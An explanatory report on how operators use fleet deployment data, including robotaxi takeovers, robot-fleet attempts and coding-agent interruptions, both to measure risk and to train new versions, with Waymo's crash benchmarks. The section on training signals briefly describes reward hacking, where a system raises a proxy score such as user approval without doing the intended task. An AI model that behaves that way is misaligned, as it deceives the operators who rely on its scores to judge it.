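# Fleet deployment data: safety signal or capability accelerant

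## What deployed systems record and the two uses of the record

Fleet deployment data are the records that operators of robotaxis, robots and AI models collect while people use those systems. They cover crashes, near misses, complaints and the moments when a person takes over from the machine. An operator can use the records to estimate how dangerous the system is or to train a new version, which is usually more capable and goes into wider use. A robotaxi fleet that crashes half as often per mile but drives three times as many miles will cause more crashes in total, so better software does not guarantee less harm. The same problem arises for AI models whose makers learn from live use.

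### One takeover, two desks

In September 2025, a Volkswagen van running self-driving software began a left turn across oncoming traffic, with no signal to stop that traffic. A bus hid an approaching car that had right of way. The software detected the car too late, and the safety driver behind the wheel took over. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) reports this as one of 30 takeovers on 26 rides by the van, a research vehicle at the Technical University of Munich. The van had recorded its sensor streams, its own motion and the main inputs and outputs of each software module, so anyone with the log could replay the seconds before the takeover.

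That log has two uses, and the first is as evidence of risk. The Munich team had an expert review every takeover and sort it into one of five classes: a critical failure, where a crash was highly probable without the driver; a precaution, where the software was misbehaving but would probably have recovered; a breach of traffic rules with no immediate danger; a deadlock, where the van had stopped safely but could not plan a way onward; and a false positive, where the driver took over although the van was driving safely and legally. The expert also looked for the cause. At the left turn, the perception software had done as well as the blocked view allowed, but the planning software could not account for a car that might be behind the bus.

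Six of the 30 takeovers were false positives. Dropping them lowers the rate from 0.127 to about 0.10 per kilometre, so nervous drivers accounted for a fifth of the apparent risk. The sorting rests on one person's judgement, as Seegert and colleagues concede, and it depends on what would have happened if the driver had done nothing, which a log alone cannot show. Engineers at the robotaxi company Waymo addressed the same question by replaying a scene in simulation without the takeover, according to Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike*.

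An engineer can also turn a log of this kind into a training example. *DTCCL* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this with self-driving buses, whose takeovers cluster at a few difficult places, such as unprotected left turns. The method extracts a short stretch of driving around the takeover and treats the human's correction as the right answer. It then generates safe and unsafe variations of the scene, retrains the planning software on them, and sends the updated software back to the buses if it passes validation.

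The second desk also needs the first desk's sorting. *DRARL* (2025), which presents a method for improving robotaxi software from real takeovers, argues that engineers should leave out those in which the driving software was not at fault. Training a van's software on the six Munich false positives would presumably make it too cautious, as the drivers were in those cases.

Companies have differed on whether the record is useful for measuring progress as well as for learning. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* presented a fall in safety-related takeovers from 0.8 to 0.2 per thousand miles between 2015 and 2016 as a sign of progress, and credited the improvement to using each takeover to teach the car. *Online to Offline* (2020), from the self-driving truck company Aurora, says that events on the road are not valuable as a measure of progress but can be very valuable for learning.

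The two uses also concern different versions of the software. The left turn is evidence about the software that was in the van in September 2025. Training on it produces different software, so the old takeover rate no longer applies to what is on the road and has to be measured again.

### Terms for counting

A fleet is a set of deployed copies of one system that share software and send records to one operator. Fleet learning means using those records to train the next version, which all the copies will run. An incident is an event during use that caused harm, broke a rule or nearly did either. A disengagement occurs when autonomous operation ends because the system failed or a person judged it necessary to take over. The left turn was both an incident and a disengagement, but either can happen without the other. A van stuck behind a parked lorry usually produces only a disengagement, and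 a car that hits a cyclist before anyone reacts may produce only an incident.

Definitions of disengagement vary, which makes published figures hard to compare. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, covered detected failures of the technology and takeovers required for safety. The Munich team counted every unplanned takeover that changed the van's steering or speed, including those that only freed it from a deadlock. California has since dropped its disengagement reports. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles judged in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that they gave no meaningful insight into safety.

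Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, and the failure rate is failures divided by exposure. The rate depends on whether exposure is measured by distance or time. The Munich van covered 236 km in 378 minutes of autonomous driving, which gives 0.127 disengagements per kilometre or 4.76 per hour. Public records can also leave out some exposure. Companies reported 9.1 million autonomous miles in California for 2023 and 4.5 million for 2024, but these figures covered only testing. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, from San Francisco's county transport authority, does not interpret the drop as a fall in driving, because Waymo was probably moving its cars from testing into commercial service.

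A failure rate is also specific to an operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds or tasks in which a system is allowed to work. The Munich route was 9.9 km long and mixed city streets, a rural road and a stretch of highway. Disengagements happened disproportionately at low speeds, near traffic lights and stationary objects. An operator could therefore lower its disengagement rate per kilometre by driving more on highways with the same software.

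### What a takeover means depends on who is driving

In supervised testing, a trained person watches a system that its developer intends to be self-driving. Under California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a draft of the state's revised rules, this test driver is expected to monitor the road, supervise the software and be able to take over immediately. A takeover reflects a professional's judgement that something was wrong or about to go wrong. Cautious drivers inflate the number of takeovers, as they did in Munich.

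Driver assistance is a different product, even where the car steers and brakes for long stretches. The same California text excludes from its definition of an autonomous vehicle any system that cannot keep driving without a person's constant control or active monitoring. The customer remains the driver and takes over as part of normal use, perhaps to avoid a crash or perhaps because they prefer another lane. A log with few takeovers is no better as evidence, since an inattentive driver may miss errors that a test driver would have caught. These records can cover an enormous number of miles, but they do not give the failure rate of the software alone because a human was driving with it.

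In driverless service, human help comes through remote assistance, in which a distant person advises a vehicle that requests help. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told US Senator Edward Markey that Aurora's assistants can only advise and that the truck's own software decides whether it can safely follow the advice. These sessions also serve both product development and safety. Aurora records and reviews them to improve the product, and its safety staff must analyse any crash that occurs during one.

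Waymo told the same senator that it has about 70 assistants on duty at any one time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. The cars' software resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before an assistant replies, so a request is a much weaker sign of trouble than a test driver's takeover. Waymo declined to publish how often the requests occur, calling the figure a trade secret. That figure is probably the closest thing a driverless service has to a disengagement rate. Tesla told the senator that its staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. California classes that as remote driving rather than assistance, and an analyst would want to count it separately.

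### How training uses the record

The bus software learns partly by imitation, copying what the human did. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Waymo trains its cars this way in simulation, using rewards and penalties, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

The score is the reward signal, and someone has to decide where it comes from. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) studies a language model that learns to shop online. The model searches a catalogue and has to buy an item with the right attributes, options and price. It makes eight attempts at each task, and training compares each attempt with the others. In one arm of the experiment, a program runs the shop and checks the purchase. In another, a second model imitates the shop,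 and its prediction of whether the purchase succeeded is the reward. After 150 rounds of training, the first agent fully succeeded on 63.5% of 200 test tasks and the second on 56.5%. Some of the gap may come from the imitation shop rather than the predicted reward. Deployed systems are often closer to the second case, because nobody can check every conversation against the truth. The operator instead scores conversations with a stand-in such as the user's approval. A system may then learn to raise the score without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

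Held-out data are records that the operator keeps out of training to test the system fairly. Suppose engineers train on the Munich left turn and the new version handles it perfectly. The software may have learned to allow for hidden cars, or it may have learned only that junction. An analyst can tell which only by testing it on left turns outside the training set. The danger of overfitting, where software does well on the cases it trained on and poorly on others, is greatest when examples are few. Yang and colleagues warn that retraining directly on sparse takeovers often leads to overfitting.

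### The counterparts for language models

The millions of simultaneous uses of one AI model also form a fleet. Exposure is measured in conversations, or in tasks when the model works as an agent, using tools to act. The events are corrections, interruptions, rollbacks (when a user undoes the model's work) and abuse reports. Abuse reports have no close match in driving because they often concern a system that did exactly what its user wanted.

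Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its output in another 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into the developers' saved versions. Yet a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for overall success. The same agents would therefore look very different if failures were counted per turn rather than per session. The developers had also volunteered to publish their logs, so they may not be typical. Baumann and colleagues suggest using the success ratings both to find patterns of failure and as a training signal.

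An interruption is as ambiguous as a safety driver's takeover. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users interrupted more because they supervised the agent differently, not because it had become worse for them. They let it run without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, against roughly 20% for new users, and stepped in when they saw a reason to. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but in 7% of interruptions the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic concludes that overseeing agents will require new infrastructure for post-deployment monitoring, which means systematically observing a system's behaviour and effects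 after release.

Deployed systems also record successes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests whether an agent can improve when the only feedback after each task is whether it was right or wrong, which the paper likens to a customer confirming that a problem is solved or a reviewer signing off. The agent stores what it learns in a memory, and the underlying model stays fixed. An agent's behaviour may therefore change between one measurement and the next even if the operator doesn't retrain the model.

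### Three views of fleet learning

One view is that fleet learning mainly lowers risk. When a human driver nearly hits a hidden car, only that driver learns from it, but a fleet can pass the lesson to every vehicle. Waymo (2023) describes its software as learning from road events across the entire fleet. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that nothing can replace miles with no human in charge, because they reveal situations that may not show up with human drivers or in simulations. If this is right, an operator that chooses not to train on its failures leaves known dangers on the road. The argument holds only if fixes work beyond the junction where the failure occurred and new versions don't introduce serious new failures.

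A second view is that fleet learning mainly adds capability and reach. Waymo says its cycle of driving and retraining "accelerates our ability to scale". The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by exposure, so as a fleet drives more, failures decrease only if the rate falls faster than exposure grows. In the 2015 and 2016 figures, the rate fell to a quarter while miles rose by half, so reportable takeovers dropped from 341 to 124. If miles had risen fivefold, takeovers would have increased by about 25% despite the same improvement in the software. Better software also lets a fleet enter new operating domains, where the old failure rate may not hold.

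On the third view, fleet learning lowers risk only if the operator reserves some of the record for measurement. Waymo acknowledged a version of this problem in its 2026 post, warning that without a strong automated critic its driving software risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo's critic also selects the driving that the software learns from, and proponents of the third view would want to test on some failures that were not used in any part of training. The fleet can't learn from those failures while they are held out. If the Munich team had set aside a third of its takeovers, it would have had 20 to train on and ten to test with, too few to detect anything but a very large change.

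## How a logged failure becomes a new version of the system

When a safety driver takes over, the log contains both the software's mistake and a person's correction. A driverless robotaxi's log contains only the mistake. Before the operator can train on that mistake, someone has to find it among millions of miles of ordinary driving and work out what the car should have done. Robot makers face the same problem once they stop stationing a person beside every machine.

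### Waymo's outer loop

Waymo's procedure depends on three pieces of software. The Driver drives the car, the Simulator produces artificial traffic for it to drive in, and the Critic evaluates real and simulated driving. Waymo adapts all three from a single large model. It then trains smaller models to imitate the large versions, which are too big to run in a car or over hundreds of millions of simulated miles.

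Waymo's "outer learning loop" begins on the road. Suppose a Waymo car had made the left turn in Munich, with a bus hiding the oncoming car, and had braked hard halfway across. The Critic automatically searches the logs of driverless trips and would probably flag the braking, since Waymo tunes it to catch rough braking and awkward turns as well as danger and traffic violations. Waymo also adds cases from rider and resident feedback. It then generates a better way of driving the same scene, such as edging forward until the car's sensors can see past the bus, and retrains the Driver on it. The retrained Driver attempts the scene in the Simulator, perhaps with the hidden car arriving a little earlier or later, and the Critic checks whether the fault is gone. The new version reaches the cars only if it then passes a safety review.

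Waymo does not explain how it generates the better behaviour, though an error at that step would train the system to do the wrong thing. A car that learned to wait for a completely clear view would never hit the hidden car, but it might also never turn at a busy junction. The simulation test would reveal this only if the Critic penalised hesitation as well as danger.

A small example of the testing step comes from 2023, when very heavy fog in San Francisco's Balboa Terrace caused trouble for Waymo's service. Waymo reran the scenario on software it released shortly afterwards, and the newer version could drive through fog that thick. Waymo does not say that it trained this version on the incident, so the improvement may already have been in development.

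The safety review covers more than the repaired scene. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo staff, treats the review as an assessment of the risk that would remain if the company went ahead with a new deployment. Waymo (2025) says it applies twelve acceptance criteria at this point. The standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, so a version with known imperfections can presumably still pass.

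After release, a separate layer of software in the car checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that fail. The logs therefore show how the Driver and this layer drive together. If the layer keeps catching a particular flaw in the Driver, the flaw may not show up in the car's behaviour, and engineers would need a record of the blocked paths to find it.

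### The inner loop, in simulation

Waymo calls its reinforcement learning in the Simulator the inner loop. The simulated traffic reacts to the Driver's actions, and the loop can start without a failure on a real road. Engineers can repeat as often as they like events that would be hard to arrange on a real freeway, such as a car cutting across three lanes.

The traffic's reactions matter because the other cars in a plain replay move exactly as they were recorded, whatever the Driver does. A swerve that would have forced another car off the road therefore looks harmless.

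Practice in simulation is inexpensive and hurts nobody, but it covers only the hazards that the Simulator can produce. The outer loop adds events that nobody thought to simulate, but only after a car has encountered them on a public road. Repairs from the outer loop then go back through the Simulator and the Critic for testing, but both come from the same model as the Driver, so they may share its blind spots.

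Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of people driving. Its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. A company with a large driverless fleet has an interest in calling driverless miles irreplaceable, but a theoretical argument older than Waymo's commercial service also supports the claim.

### Why a system needs its own mistakes

Imitation learning trains a policy, the part of a system that chooses an action in each situation, to copy an expert's recorded actions. A good driver rarely drifts towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from it. When the trained policy makes a small error, the car ends up slightly closer to the kerb than the expert ever was. The policy has less training data for that position, so it is more likely to err again, and the next error takes the car even further from the situations in the recordings.

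Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give bounds on how bad this can get. Take a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and a policy that departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. Over the whole task, the policy's expected cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

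T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε. The other comes from the number of steps left after that mistake, which can be nearly T, because the policy may not recover before the task ends.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It lets the imperfect policy act, and an expert labels each situation that the policy gets into with the action the expert would have taken. Training then runs on these labels together with all the earlier data, the new policy acts in its turn, and the cycle repeats. The excess cost is now at most about

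uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the policy makes one mistake in ten thousand steps. The bound for plain imitation is 100² × 0.0001 = 1, or about one extra mistake in every 100-step run. With u = 1, the bound for DAgger is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, or one extra mistake in a hundred runs. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound to 4 for plain imitation and 0.02 for DAgger. These bounds describe the worst case and hold only up to constants.

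The comparison favors DAgger in two ways. It uses the same ε for both methods, but for plain imitation ε is the error rate in situations the expert meets, while for DAgger it is the error rate in situations the policy itself gets into, which may be stranger and harder to learn. The DAgger bound also stays low only if u is small, which requires that the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes. A driver can steer back from the kerb within a second or two, but may be able to do nothing after taking over a car that is already broadside to oncoming traffic. If one error can add as much loss as failing the whole task, u is about 100 and the DAgger bound is back at 1.

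Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later found, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that part of the gap came from how earlier work had trained and analysed plain imitation. They studied policies trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. If the expert is consistent, the same policy applies at every step and the policy is flexible enough to match the expert, then the excess cost of plain imitation also grows only in proportion to T. Interactive methods such as DAgger cannot improve on that without further assumptions. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons the usual assumptions are too coarse to capture.

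For machines that move, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) points the other way. It considers actions that can take any value in a range, such as a steering angle or the position of a robot's joint, and finds that imitation errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in control problems that look easy. If the system being controlled is unstable, no method that learns from recorded demonstrations alone can avoid this. The paper also finds that plain imitation avoids the problem when the expert's data are spread widely enough. The policy therefore needs examples of how to act when slightly off course. An expert could supply some by going off course deliberately, but a deployed system goes off course without being told to, in situations that its own weaknesses lead to.

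### From a takeover to a label

The original DAgger needs an expert to say what the right action was in every situation the policy reaches. This is awkward with a moving car or robot arm, because an expert who isn't at the controls has to guess how they would have used them. In a variant called human-gated DAgger, a person watches, takes control when something is going wrong, and then hands control back to the policy. The person's actions while in control become the labels.

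*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) builds on this with RECAP, a method that also learns from what the robot did by itself. The paper's model, from the company Physical Intelligence, turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The robot attempts a task many times, sometimes with a person ready to take over, and people record whether each attempt succeeded. A second network learns from those outcomes to estimate how many steps remain until success at any moment. The value of a moment is the negative of that number, and moments in failed attempts get a very low value.

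The method can then score any stretch of the robot's behaviour by its advantage, which measures whether the stretch went better or worse than expected:

advantage = value after − value before − steps taken.

Suppose the network estimates that a robot folding a box has 200 steps to go, and 50 steps later it estimates 140. The advantage is −140 + 200 − 50 = 10, which means the robot did slightly better than expected. If the robot instead crumpled the cardboard and the estimate rose to 230, the advantage is −230 + 200 − 50 = −80.

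RECAP reduces this score to a label, which is positive if the advantage is above a threshold set for the task and negative otherwise. During training, the model usually receives the label as input along with the camera images. Clumsy attempts are therefore still useful, because the model learns to associate them with the negative label and good behaviour with the positive one. In use, it always receives the positive label, which prompts it to produce the good behaviour.

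After a takeover, RECAP labels the person's actions positive regardless of their score. It does not automatically penalize the robot's actions just before the takeover. It usually labels them negative if the estimate of the remaining steps was already rising, but they may stay positive if the person stepped in before anything had visibly gone wrong.

The rule for corrections is less careful. It makes sense only if people always correct well, an assumption Amin and colleagues acknowledge. They add that even experts intervene inconsistently and that intervening is itself disruptive. The rule would have treated the six needless takeovers of the Munich van as examples of good driving. Amin and colleagues use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and rely on the robot's own attempts to refine details such as speed.

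On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, adding this experience more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. For box assembly, each round of training used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with human interventions. Completions per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice their original level after the second.

The team also tried to remove one fault, a tendency to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, produced a policy that succeeded 97% of the time. This is good evidence that logged failures can be used to remove a known fault. But the test used a single orange shirt laid flat in a fixed position, so it gives little idea of how well such a repair would work in other conditions.

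Each round of RECAP starts again from the same pre-trained model, not the previous version, and trains it on everything the robots have recorded for the task so far. The team found that restarting this way helps avoid gradual drift.

### Ninety-six robots with one policy

RECAP can work without corrections, but people still provided them in most of its tests. An operator with thousands of robots cannot post an expert beside each one. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) examines how far a fleet can improve from its own actions. Chao Yu led the team, which came from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI. They used up to 96 two-armed robots on five tabletop tasks, the longest of which was packing a phone and its accessories into a box and closing the lid.

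People did much of the teaching before the fleet took over. They demonstrated each task by remote control, then supervised the robots and corrected them, as in human-gated DAgger. The average success rate rose from 36.3% to 81.0% with these corrections, as the theory would predict, although the corrected policies were also trained on more data.

From this point on, nobody showed the robots what to do. Each robot ran the shared policy, and an operator marked every attempt as a success or a failure. The policy was trained to imitate the successful attempts, and the failures were used to choose which parts of them to emphasize. The training software took about three seconds from shortly before a failed attempt ended and searched the successful attempts for the stretches most similar in camera view and arm position. It then made the closest matches, typically ten, come up more often in training.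 If one robot toppled the lid of the phone box, training would concentrate on moments when other robots had placed the lid properly. Unlike RECAP, the method never trains on the failed actions.

| Task | Demonstrations only | With human corrections | After fleet learning | Robots in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 16 |
| Folding clothes | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 16 |
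| Charging a phone | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 16 |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 32 |
| Packaging a phone | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 96 |

Each figure comes from 120 attempts on two robots that had supplied no training data, so the policies had learned more than the quirks of the robots they were trained on. The test robots were the same model as the training robots and did the same tasks, so the tests did not measure how well the policies would work on another model or a new task.

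Fleet size had a large effect. On phone packaging, fleet learning lowered the success rate from 79.2% to 50.8% with four robots and to 70.8% with eight, but raised it to 86.7% with 16, 92.5% with 32, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96. The smallest fleet tested lowered the success rate on all five tasks, though the drops for flowers and clothes were small enough to be chance. The team suggests that small fleets collect too narrow a range of successes to match the failures they encounter. Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data, and the experiment cannot separate the benefit of more robots from that of more attempts.

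When the team turned off the search and let 16 robots imitate their successes at random, performance on phone packaging fell to 64.2%, well below where it had started. The robots did best when they received an updated policy every 500 training steps, and worse at intervals of 100 or 1,500. They received these updates while training continued, with operators watching for danger. Updating during training is far less risky for a robot that might drop a phone charger than for a car.

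The fleet still needed human work, but of a different kind. During the run with 96 robots, which lasted a little under seven hours excluding the lunch break, the fleet completed 9,834 attempts, or 24 a minute. People had to judge each attempt and put the phone, box and accessories back in place. On average, only 65 robots were moving at any moment. Faults took up 1.3% of robot time, so most of the idle time was probably spent waiting for people. An operator that doubled its fleet would not need more experts to steer the robots, but people would have to do about twice as much labeling and resetting unless the operator automated that work.

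The study also casts some doubt on RECAP's assumption that people correct robots well. Six operators packaged phones by remote control, and their success rates ranged from 25% to 95%. Chao Yu's team ran its own version of RECAP for comparison, which reached 75.0% on this task. This is a weak test of RECAP, because the team gave it only one round of training and far fewer attempts than the 96 robots had collected.

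### Which moments reach the operator

All of these methods learn only from what the operator receives. In the 96-robot study, every attempt an operator labelled went in full to the training servers. A typical phone-packaging attempt took up 1.58 gigabytes, so the day's run came to roughly 15 terabytes, sent over a dedicated high-speed link. Sending everything is practical when all the robots are on one site.

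In a talk at a computer vision conference in 2021, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described how the company collected training data from customers' cars. Tesla had written 221 triggers, which are rules for saving a short clip when something looks informative. A trigger might fire when the camera and radar disagreed, or when the software's detection of a vehicle flickered on and off. Tesla labelled the clips, trained a network on them and put the network back into customers' cars in shadow mode, where it made predictions without controlling anything. Triggers then collected its errors for the next round. After seven rounds Tesla had about a million clips of around ten seconds each. The company has since rebuilt much of its driving software, so the triggers have probably changed.

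Triggers efficiently collect more examples of problems that engineers already know about, but they miss failures that set off no rule. If a customer's car made the Munich left turn and the hidden car arrived two seconds later, the software could turn without allowing for it while the driver noticed nothing, no sensors disagreed and nobody braked. The car would have made the same mistake as the van, but no clip would record it. Triggered clips also leave out most uneventful driving, so the operator cannot calculate a failure rate from them without counting exposure separately.

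Shadow mode has another limitation, which follows from the theory behind DAgger. Because a person is driving, the network sees only the situations that human drivers get into. Shadow mode can show that the software would have chosen differently at a given moment, but not where that choice would have led or whether the software could have recovered. When the software steers and the customer supervises, the record includes situations that the software caused, up to the moment the customer takes over.

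Keeping every attempt still leaves gaps in the data. In the robot study, the record of an attempt stayed at the robot until someone labelled it, and if the control software crashed partway through, the partial record was lost. The training data therefore did not show what the arms were doing when the software crashed, which a safety engineer might well want to know. Labelling each attempt as a success or failure also hides near misses. If a robot fumbled the charger and recovered, the attempt still counted as a success, and the fumble was included in the behaviour to be imitated.

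Waymo's approach comes closer to keeping everything, since the Critic examines the millions of miles its cars drive each week. However, Waymo does not specify in its accounts of the loop how much of each drive the cars upload. Selection happens when the Critic flags driving, so any failure it misclassifies as good driving is missed. These omissions are easier to repair if the full log still exists, because engineers who discover a new type of failure can improve the Critic and search last year's driving for earlier cases. With triggered clips, a new trigger will only find cases from then on.

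## The view that fleet learning chiefly lowers risk

Supporters of fleet learning point out that any one driver seldom meets a particular hazard. Suppose a bus hiding an oncoming car causes a near miss once in every million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have that near miss about once in 83 years. Waymo's cars cover more than four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), so the fleet would have about four a week. Engineers can use the first near miss to fix the software in every car, and if the fix works, the failure need not happen again.

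### Learning from real use

Supporters also rely on Waymo's claim that nothing can replace driverless miles. A human driver who hangs back from a badly parked van, for example, removes the problem before the software has to solve it. Waymo therefore calls it a "false summit" to keep improving a driver-assistance system in the hope that it will one day drive alone. The most direct evidence for the claim would be a count of the hazards that only driverless cars have found, but Waymo gives none. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with years of driverless data over rivals that hope newer AI will let them catch up.

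Sending every car the same software spreads mistakes as fast as repairs, so the argument that fleet learning chiefly lowers risk depends on a good check before release. Waymo applies its twelve release criteria to software updates that affect safety, to new service areas and to new vehicle models. Reviewers look at driving performance, known risks and what the company has done about them, and whether its monitoring would catch new ones. A steering committee and a safety board oversee the decision. Waymo later checks the predictions it made at release against its crash record. The company judges its own product throughout, and Favarò and colleagues caution that the criteria work only where a company already has sound safety management.

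OpenAI reasons in a similar way about language models. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases gradually more capable systems and learns from how people use each one. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected a sudden jump to world-changing AI. It thought the best way to prepare was to treat existing systems with extra caution, so it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects steady progress, with each model a useful guide to the next, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

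The strength of this view depends largely on how closely successive models resemble each other. A robotaxi's next version will face the same junctions, but a more capable language model can attempt things that its predecessor could not. OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and says that it may limit some future models to trusted users or constrained settings. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks later revealed failures that the company's tests had missed, which engineers then used to write new tests.

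Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objects that the doctrine tips OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). With robotaxis, outsiders can at least check what happened after release.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

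| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |

The figures for serious injuries work out at about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

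Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets, leaving out freeways because its own cars have driven too few miles on them.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if an analyst compared it with one crash per 200 miles.

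Waymo adjusts the human figures in two more ways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes per mile. It also raises the injury-crash figure to account for the estimated 32% of these crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this second adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo does not adjust for unreported crashes involving serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything understates its advantage in those categories.

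Each rate has a 95% confidence interval to account for chance. The method assumes crashes are independent, and its intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. Chance matters with only three serious crashes. The exact interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so against an expected 58 the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. These intervals do not account for errors in the benchmark. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

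### What insurers and outside researchers found

Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers covering the first 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, did a more independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the operators' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. This reduction is smaller than the one Waymo reports, but the comparison includes minor crashes and does not adjust for unreported human crashes.

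Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes were reportable may explain the difference between cities. The choice of comparison area probably matters too, because Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's San Francisco cars with drivers in a region that includes Oakland and other surrounding areas.

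The San Francisco figures also show how much a benchmark can depend on how it is built. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes there at about 1.3 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, which includes the allowance for unreported crashes and gives extra weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is still roughly 47% lower than the human rate from Teoh and colleagues, which leaves out both adjustments.

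Insurance claims data do not depend on which crashes people report to the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the result as 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among human drivers overall.

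All of these studies need mileage data, and Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough of it. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoids this need by comparing the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. Turns across oncoming traffic, like the left turn in Munich, accounted for less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. That fits Waymo's figures, which show 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections where 404 were expected. Jang's method cannot show whether an operator's cars crash more or less often than people do. Jang also relied on a language model to sort the crashes using descriptions the operators wrote.

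### Disputes over the comparison

Critics argue that the average human driver is too low a benchmark. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls it unfair to compare a new robotaxi, with modern airbags and automatic braking, with a population that includes impaired drivers and people in cars more than 20 years old. A robotaxi could be safer than that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

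Waymo replies that the average is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on the roads as they are. When Swiss Re compared Waymo only with recent models, the reductions were still 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury, so newer equipment explains little of the gap. Waymo can't make a similar comparison to account for impaired drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while drunk.

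A robotaxi ride often replaces a ride with a paid driver, who may be more careful than average. Waymo says that public data on such drivers do not cover a wide enough range of crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made an early comparison using mileage from Uber drivers in San Francisco, but by then Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles there.

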